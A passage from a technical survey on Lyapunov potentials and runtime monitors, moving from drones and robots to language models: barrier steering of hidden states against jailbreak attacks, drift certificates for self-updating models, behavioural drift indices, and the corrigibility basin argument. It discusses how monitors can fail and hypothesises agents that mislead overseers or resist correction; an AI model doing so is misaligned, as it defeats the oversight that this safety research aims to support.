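| PredPM, third setting | 1,000 | 99.09% | 91.67% |

CertPM, which monitors the certificate as well as the policy, reduced unsafe time from 6.01 to 0.87 per cent, while monitoring only the policy reduced it to 3.39 per cent. CertPM also used fewer recorded states. One likely reason is that its alarms include states from which the drone can still avoid a collision, so the learner gets examples of how to avoid one.

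These percentages are shares of flight time. Each flight lasts about two minutes, so 0.87 per cent is about one second per flight on average. That could mean a brief violation in most flights or longer ones in a few. After repair, the barrier function still failed its rate condition about 9 per cent of the time, so it was not a valid certificate.

Yu and colleagues state that repair comes with no guarantee and could in principle produce a worse policy, although they never observed this. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time. The flights it monitors may include real violations, which are acceptable in a simulator but not over a city.

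### Needless stops

In the robot test, at least 54 of the 137 alarms occurred in runs that would have stayed inside the workspace. Under the 10-newton force, no run left the workspace, but the monitor stopped half of them. These stops prevented the completion of only two tasks, because the faults had already made most tasks impossible.

Where faults are rare, the monitor would make more unnecessary stops for each exit it prevents. Suppose one run in 100 has a fault like those in the test, and 5 per cent of fault-free runs raise an alarm. The monitor would then stop about 5.7 per cent of all runs, and only about one stop in 16 would prevent an exit. That may be worthwhile if a stop takes a minute and an exit injures someone, but it may not be if each stop ruins a batch of semiconductors. An engineer can reduce the disruption with a milder first response, such as slower movement, as long as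 it also keeps the system in the recoverable region.

### When stopping is unsafe

Some systems have no safe way to stop. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a car that stops in a tunnel may cause a collision. The fallback for such systems must keep operating until the system reaches a safe state. De Niz divides a drone's mission into a sequence of waypoints, each with its own safe region. The fallback can then hold the drone near the current waypoint until the battery runs out.

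Handing control to a person takes time. A median warning of 2.6 seconds may be enough for brakes, but it is short for someone who must first work out what has gone wrong. Some actions are irreversible. Stopping an agent after it has sent a payment doesn't recover the money, so the monitor has to check such actions before the agent takes them.

### A new policy needs a new certificate

If the engineer retrains the policy after an alarm, they must treat the new policy as uncertified until they have verified the potential again, as with any other policy update. In the meantime, the fallback can still protect the system, because its recoverable region doesn't depend on the new policy. This holds only if the fallback's model is still correct and the new policy cannot move the system further between checks than the switching rule allows.

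The old certificate may still be usable after an update that restores the system's original behaviour. Cao and colleagues designed their correction to make each command move the arm as it had before the fault, and they kept the original barrier functions. The monitor still raised alarms in 33 of the 180 corrected runs, and the policy completed its task in only one of those 33.

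## Potentials for language models and self-updating models

In the cooling example, one thermometer can measure the state. A language model has billions of parameters and computes thousands of intermediate numbers for every word it writes, so an engineer must first choose a smaller state from which to compute a potential. Published proposals use the model's internal activations while it writes, its parameters while it trains, or scores of its output. They differ in whether a low potential means a low risk of harm, whether someone has proved the drift condition or only assumed it, and whether anyone has tested the method on a trained model.

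### Steering hidden states with a learned barrier

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer of the network produces a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) treat the hidden states at one layer as a system's trajectory and try to keep it away from states associated with harmful text.

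A neural network b is trained to be at least zero on hidden states from safe responses and negative on those from unsafe ones, so here a high value means safety. The labels apply to whole responses, so every token of a harmful answer counts as unsafe, including its harmless opening words.

Let h₁ be the hidden state at the previous token and h₂ the one that the model has just computed. If b(h₂) is negative, the method replaces the move v = h₂ − h₁ with the closest move u that satisfies

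g·u + c·b(h₂) ≥ 0,

where g is the gradient of b at h₂ and c is the steering strength. The solution adds to v the smallest multiple of g that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose b is 0.1 at the previous token and −0.2 at the new one, g has length 1, and c is 0.01. If b is roughly linear, the move lowered it by 0.3. The inequality requires a rise of at least 0.002, so the method adds 0.302 in the direction of g, which cancels the unsafe part of the move and brings b to 0.102. But if b was already −0.2 at the previous token and the new move leaves it there, the correction raises b by only 0.002. At this rate of 1 per cent per token, the violation would take about 69 tokens to halve.

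The method imposes this inequality, which resembles a drift condition, on the hidden state instead of proving that the language model satisfies it. Tran and colleagues assume that the controller can choose the whole move, and that the difference between successive hidden states describes the dynamics well for one step. A real language model computes the next hidden state from the whole text, including the token it has just chosen, and the theorem does not limit that state. The theorem also applies to b, not to the text, so if b is positive on a harmful response, the method does not change that response. Tran and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on the learned barrier capturing the intended safety property.

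Several barriers can work together. Tran and colleagues combine barriers b₁ to b_K into

B = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K)),

which is smooth and never exceeds the smallest of them. With κ = 100 and two barriers at 0.02 and 0.05, B is 0.0195. If B is at least zero, so is every barrier. The price is a small loss of room, since 14 equal barriers must all be at least 0.026 before B reaches zero. In a test with one barrier for each of 14 risk categories, the harmful share of a small model's responses fell from 22.77 per cent to an average of 4.74 per cent with a single barrier and 0.86 per cent with all 14.

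The main experiment used four trained language models. In the table, "nine attacks" is the average success rate of nine known methods for eliciting harmful answers. The adaptive attack searches for prompts that defeat the defended model. "Harmless refused" is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and the last column is its score on school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the percentage without and with steering:

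| Model | Nine attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless refused | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The barrier's training data came from the same nine attack methods as the test data, although the harmful requests in the test were new. The adaptive attack better indicates how the barrier performs against someone trying to defeat it, and it still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. An attacker who can choose the prompt can influence the hidden states that b takes as input, much as the cooling agent could influence its thermometer.

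Tran and colleagues report that the models kept their general abilities, which is true of three of the four. The exception is Qwen2-1.5B, whose mathematics score fell by half. The score fell just as far with a tenth of the steering strength and with three other steering methods at the same layer, so the size of the correction is probably not the cause.

Stronger steering defends better against the adaptive attack but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising c from 0.01 to 1 cut the attack's success rate from 24.8 to 2.7 per cent. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 29 to 77 per cent and lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 56 to 38 per cent. Speed is a smaller concern, since each correction takes about 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds for the closest earlier method, which searches for a corrected state by gradient descent.

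### Keeping a margin from the boundary

A barrier allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the unsafe region, where a small error in the model or the classifier could push it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum clearance. Let m be the amount by which a toxicity score lies below its limit. In their example the limit is 0.5, m must never fall below 0.1, and the controller tries to restore it to 0.3. Their potential is

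V(m) = ln(m/(m − 0.1)),

which is 0.22 at m = 0.5, 0.41 at m = 0.3 and 2.40 at m = 0.11, and grows to infinity as m approaches 0.1. Such a function is called a *barrier Lyapunov function*.

They require

dV/dt ≤ −2(V − V(0.3)).

A clearance of 0.15 must grow at a rate of at least 0.10, while a clearance of 0.5 may shrink at a rate of up to 0.73. The target value V(0.3) is needed because toxicity cannot be negative, so m cannot exceed 0.5 and V cannot fall to zero.

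The controller adjusts the first token of the sequence, while the score depends on the last. The adjustment affects the score only through the network's attention mechanism, so it can change how fast the clearance is accelerating but not its present speed. Singh and colleagues therefore track a second quantity, the clearance's actual speed minus the required speed, and choose the control so that this quantity stays non-negative if it starts that way. V then obeys the inequality, and m never falls below the smaller of its starting value and 0.3.

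The proof assumes an idealised network in which depth is continuous time and tokens move on the surface of an ellipsoid. It also assumes no random token sampling, no causal masking and no limit on the control. The score must be smooth, and the control must be able to influence it throughout the region where the guarantee applies. As that influence weakens, the required correction grows without limit, as it did for the reciprocal barriers described earlier. A prompt with a clearance below 0.3 qualifies for the guarantee only if its clearance is already growing fast enough.

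An engineer can replace a classifier that isn't smooth with a smooth approximation. If their outputs never differ by more than 0.03, a clearance of 0.1 on the approximation guarantees a clearance of at least 0.07 on the original.

Singh and colleagues simulated two tokens moving on a circle, with toxicity defined as distance from a chosen direction. Over 150 runs, their controller's median closest approach to the limit was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier. It still breached the minimum clearance of 0.1 in 1.3 per cent of runs, possibly because the simulation updates the control at intervals, while the theorem covers only continuous updates. It also used 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary barrier. Under a worst-case disturbance of size 0.1, toxicity crossed the limit itself in 18 per cent of runs, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary barrier.

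Singh and colleagues prove a result about a toy system. They make no claims about deployed language models, and they did not measure the safety or quality of any text. Tran and colleagues tested real models, but their theorem covers only one step of an assumed dynamics.

### Several models that update together

Activations change within a single response, but a model that keeps training can also become dangerous more slowly, through changes to its parameters. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies several models that update themselves and influence one another, for example through shared training data or a shared reward signal.

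Let W_k be the deviation of model k's parameters from an approved reference. In practice this would be a short list of numbers, such as the settings of a small trainable add-on, and not the full set of parameters. The potential is half the sum of the squared deviations,

V = ½(|W₁|² + … + |W_K|²).

Each model returns towards its reference at a rate a. The others influence it with strength γ, which here means the *coupling*. A matrix A lists how much weight each model gives to each of the others, and every row adds up to 1. Leaving out noise and a shared constant, the law is

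dW_k/dt = −aW_k − γ(A_k1·W₁ + … + A_kK·W_K).

With two models, x and y, this becomes dx/dt = −ax − γy and dy/dt = −ay − γx. Their sum shrinks at the rate a + γ, but their difference grows at the rate γ − a. If a = 0.1 and γ = 0.15, either model alone would return to its reference. When the two are coupled, they push each other in opposite directions, and their difference grows at a rate of 5 per cent per unit of time, doubling about every 14 units.

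For a larger network, the danger comes from whichever pattern of deviations the matrix A reverses most strongly. Its strength is the size of A's most negative eigenvalue, λ, and the models stay stable as long as

γ < a/|λ|.

Nagaraj compares three networks of five models with a = 0.1. In the complete network, every model influences every other equally. In the ring, each model responds to its two neighbours. In the star, four outer models respond only to a central one, which responds to their average.

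| Network | λ | Critical coupling | Simulated | Largest coupling that V certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.404 | 0.40 |
| Ring | −0.809 | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Star | −1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.08 |

The complete network tolerates the most coupling because opposite deviations among the other models partly cancel. In the star, the centre can move one way while all the outer models move the other. The last column is lower for the star because its influences are unequal in the two directions. Between 0.08 and 0.10 the star is stable, but V can rise before it falls, so V is too strict a test there. A potential that weights the models differently could close this gap.

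The ranking of the networks holds for five models but not for every number of models. In a ring of six, neighbours can alternate in opposite directions all the way round, so the most negative eigenvalue is −1 and the ring has the same critical coupling as the star.

The result also depends on the sign of the coupling. Nagaraj describes each model as pulled towards an average of the others and a shared target, but in the equation each model is pushed away from the others' deviations. If the models instead moved towards one another's parameters, through a term γ(average of the others − W_k), the same calculation would show that they are stable at every coupling strength. Before using any of these thresholds, an engineer would need to measure which kind of influence shared training has.

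Nagaraj also argues that monitoring models one by one can miss a coordinated drift. In a simulation of ten uncoupled models, a hidden push raised the average potential of each by 66 per cent. None exceeded its own alarm threshold, but their total exceeded the joint one. However, the individual thresholds were twice the normal level, while the joint threshold was only 1.5 times. If the individual thresholds had also been 1.5 times the normal level, nine of the ten models would have raised an alarm. Monitoring the total still helps because random fluctuations partly average out, so a monitor can use a lower threshold without more false alarms.

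### Why checking the inequality at the live weights is vacuous

A firm might want to show a regulator every day that its models still satisfy the drift condition, without revealing their parameters. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method that can establish a statement about secret data. The obvious statement to prove is that the inequality

drift of V ≤ −αV + β

holds at today's parameters, where α and β are declared constants. Nagaraj shows that this check is worthless.

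For five uncoupled models with four coordinates each and the noise level from Nagaraj's simulations, the exact drift of V is 0.025 − 0.2V per unit of time. If the firm declares the looser bound 0.03 − 0.15V, the bound exceeds the drift by 0.005 + 0.05V. This margin is positive whatever V is, so checking the bound at one particular set of parameters adds no information. The margin also grows with V. It is 0.011 at V's normal level of 0.125, and 50,000 if the parameters have diverged and V is a million.

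A stable system would hardly ever get that far, but the real system may not follow the declared law. If the models are coupled above the critical strength, their parameters diverge. The check still computes a large negative drift, because it inserts those parameters into a formula that uses the declared coefficients. Nagaraj's proof assumes that these coefficients lie in the certified range. The inequality could fail with the true coefficients of an unstable system.

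The evidence process described earlier does not have this defect, because it compares the potential with its next observed value and doesn't need to calculate the drift from a formula. If V is 1,000, the declared bound requires it to fall at about 150 per unit of time. If V instead rises to 1,050, the monitor can count that rise as evidence against the bound.

Nagaraj proposes proving instead that the declared coupling is below the level V can certify. The proof requires only the matrix A and the constants a and γ, and the firm would produce it once for each configuration. It prevents a firm from misreporting the arithmetic, but not from declaring a matrix that doesn't describe its models.

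For daily monitoring, Nagaraj suggests checking whether V stays below its long-run bound, β/α. This check can fail, so it carries information. But the bound applies to the average of V, which means V can exceed it even in a healthy system. With the exact constants for the five uncoupled models, β/α is 0.125, and V in a healthy system is above that about 46 per cent of the time. A threshold of about 0.2 would reduce this to 5 per cent at any one check. Despite these arguments, firms following the paper's governance workflow would still submit the vacuous proof every day.

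The link between the potential and harm is also an assumption. V measures distance from the reference, but a small parameter change could make a model dangerous and a large one could improve it. If engineers moved the reference after each approved update, the total change could grow unnoticed. Nagaraj did not test a trained network. The simulations use the same linear equations as the proofs, and Nagaraj says they confirm the algebra but do not show that real models behave this way.

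### Drift scores computed from behaviour

A monitor can score what a model does instead of its parameters. In *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), the language model Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. The paper calls this recursive self-improvement, but the changes came from new prompts, not retraining.

After each revision, a program computes a *goal drift index*, which compares the current answer with the original one:

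The formula is 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in format + 0.12 × change in vocabulary.

The change in meaning is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two answers. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to a small set of answers that people had labelled as drifted or not.

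The original answer is a fixed reference point, so small changes cannot disappear between revisions. But the index measures change, not harm. Replacing a safe drug dose with a lethal one may change only a single digit. If s is 0.98, the change in meaning adds less than 0.004 to the index, while correcting an entirely wrong program can add far more.

The average index gave little sign of the problems that a separate set of rules found. On the truthfulness tasks, the index averaged 0.354, well below the threshold, yet the rules recorded 170 violations, including 91 fabrications. The programming and mathematics tasks had similar averages, 0.320 and 0.330, but no violations.

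These measurements on a trained model do not establish a drift condition. The index starts at zero because the first answer is identical to itself, so it can only rise at first. In the experiment, it levelled off after three to five revisions on average, but kept trending upward on 68 of the 189 tasks. The threshold also has no false-alarm guarantee over a whole run of repeated checks.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the low drift to their safeguards, but they did not run the same tasks without those safeguards. Average scores rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks on which revision converged, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent. The reported count of 173 out of 189 matches the higher figure.

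Marín and Chaudhary propose a *viability index* for agents that take actions, such as transferring money. The index lies between −1 and 1 and falls as an agent's estimated risk approaches its estimated capacity. A program fits a straight line to recent values to predict when the agent will leave its safe region. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the index has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 over 20 actions. The line predicts that the index will reach 0 after another 80 actions. If the decline speeds up, the index will reach 0 sooner, so the prediction is reliable only while the trend stays close to a straight line.

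Marín and Chaudhary's system, RiskGate, may respond to a falling index only by tightening its limits or stopping the agent. They prove that it always has a permitted response, because stopping is always permitted. They hypothesize that whether tightening alone can keep an agent within its safe region depends on how quickly tightening works compared with how quickly the agent drifts, but they leave this for later tests.

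They expect that an unattended agent will usually cross some limit within hundreds of actions of the first sign of trouble. They cite Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), in which, by their account, success fell by 42 per cent across 847 workflows and drift typically began after 73 interactions. Those workflows were simulated. They also cite a two-week test of live agents that recorded eleven failures, including an agent stuck in a loop for nine days. The live test shows that agents can fail over time, but neither source shows that the viability index would have predicted the failures.

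### The claim that nearly aligned agents correct themselves

Marín and Chaudhary expect agents to drift towards danger, but some writers on AI alignment have argued that an agent close enough to what its developers want will drift closer to it. In the essay *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) considers agents that help people notice and correct their mistakes. Such an agent would try to help its overseers find any remaining flaw in it. If it helped to design a successor, it would try to make the successor correctable too. Christiano concludes that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more so, and describes corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes. Developers would then only have to get the agent approximately right.

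Roger Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024) makes a similar argument about agents that try to learn human values. An agent that roughly cares about people, and knows it may be wrong about their interests, has a reason to understand those interests better. Dearnaley argues that a capable agent could reach this conclusion even if nobody had built it to learn values, as long as its goals were already close enough.

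Both arguments amount to a drift condition. Let V measure the agent's misalignment, from 0 for an agent that fully supports its own correction to 1 for one that fully resists it. The claim is that, for some level v < 1, the next update lowers V on average by at least some ε whenever V is below v but not already very low. The basin is the set of states where V is below v. The update includes everything that changes the agent, such as training, new memories and the design of a successor, so the condition applies to the extended state.

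A simple model shows how such a basin could arise. Suppose each update reduces V by 0.1 × V(1 − V) on average. The factor V reflects that a well-aligned agent has little left to correct, and the factor 1 − V that a badly misaligned agent resists correction. On average, V then falls from every level between 0 and 1, but slowly near both ends and fastest at V = 0.5, where it falls by 0.025 per update.

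Certifying anything about a real agent would require measuring V, and none of the quantities proposed above would suffice. Distance from an approved set of parameters, or from an original answer, would rise as a flawed agent corrected itself, because it would be moving away from a flawed starting point. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their index may miss a misalignment that was present from the start. A measure based on the overseers' approval would also be unreliable, because an agent could raise approval by misleading them. V would have to reflect what the agent would do in untested situations, including ones where it could successfully resist correction.

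### What could push an agent out of the basin

*The Alignment Stability Problem* (Seth Herd, 2023) argues that aligning a system and keeping it aligned are separate problems, and that researchers have paid less attention to the second. An agent built from neural networks may keep learning after its developers align it. What it learns can change the concepts its goals depend on, even if nobody intends to change the goals.

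In the simple model, this adds a push to every update. If learning raises V by a constant amount on average, the balance between the push and the correction determines where the agent ends up:

| Push per update | V settles near | Edge of the basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.03 | – | no basin |

Once the push exceeds 0.025, it outweighs the correction at every level, so V rises wherever the agent starts. Christiano and Herd can therefore both be right about the direction of the forces they describe. Their conclusions differ over the size of those forces, which neither essay measures.

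When the push is 0.01, V falls by at least 0.006 per update on average while it is between 0.2 and 0.8. By Ville's inequality, an agent that starts at V = 0.4 then has at most a 50 per cent chance of reaching 0.8 before it falls to 0.2. This guarantee is weak for an agent that may be impossible to correct once it has left the basin.

Random errors matter as well as systematic ones. If every update has at least some fixed chance of taking the agent out of the basin, the agent eventually leaves it. How soon depends heavily on the size of the errors. In the cooling example, suppose the edge of the basin is 1 degree from the target. With noise of 0.1 degrees per step, the room crosses the edge about once in 100,000 steps. With noise of 0.2 degrees, it crosses about once in 80 steps, even though the controller corrects errors just as strongly.

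A defender of the basin claim could reply that a better-aligned and more capable agent will also make fewer errors when it updates itself. If the chances of leaving the basin at each update then add up to a small total, the agent will probably stay in it forever. But a more capable agent may update itself more often and make larger changes, which raises that total.

Researchers could test part of the claim by training models with a known flaw at several levels of severity, letting each model revise its own instructions or training data, and then measuring the flaw with a test the model had no part in designing. If mild flaws shrank on average and severe ones grew, the edge of a basin for that flaw would lie between those levels of severity. The result might not hold for other flaws or more capable models.

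None of the five proposals above reports such an experiment or describes an AI developer that has relied on a potential in a safety case for training. They are research papers, not surveys of industry practice, so a developer may have used one without it appearing in them.
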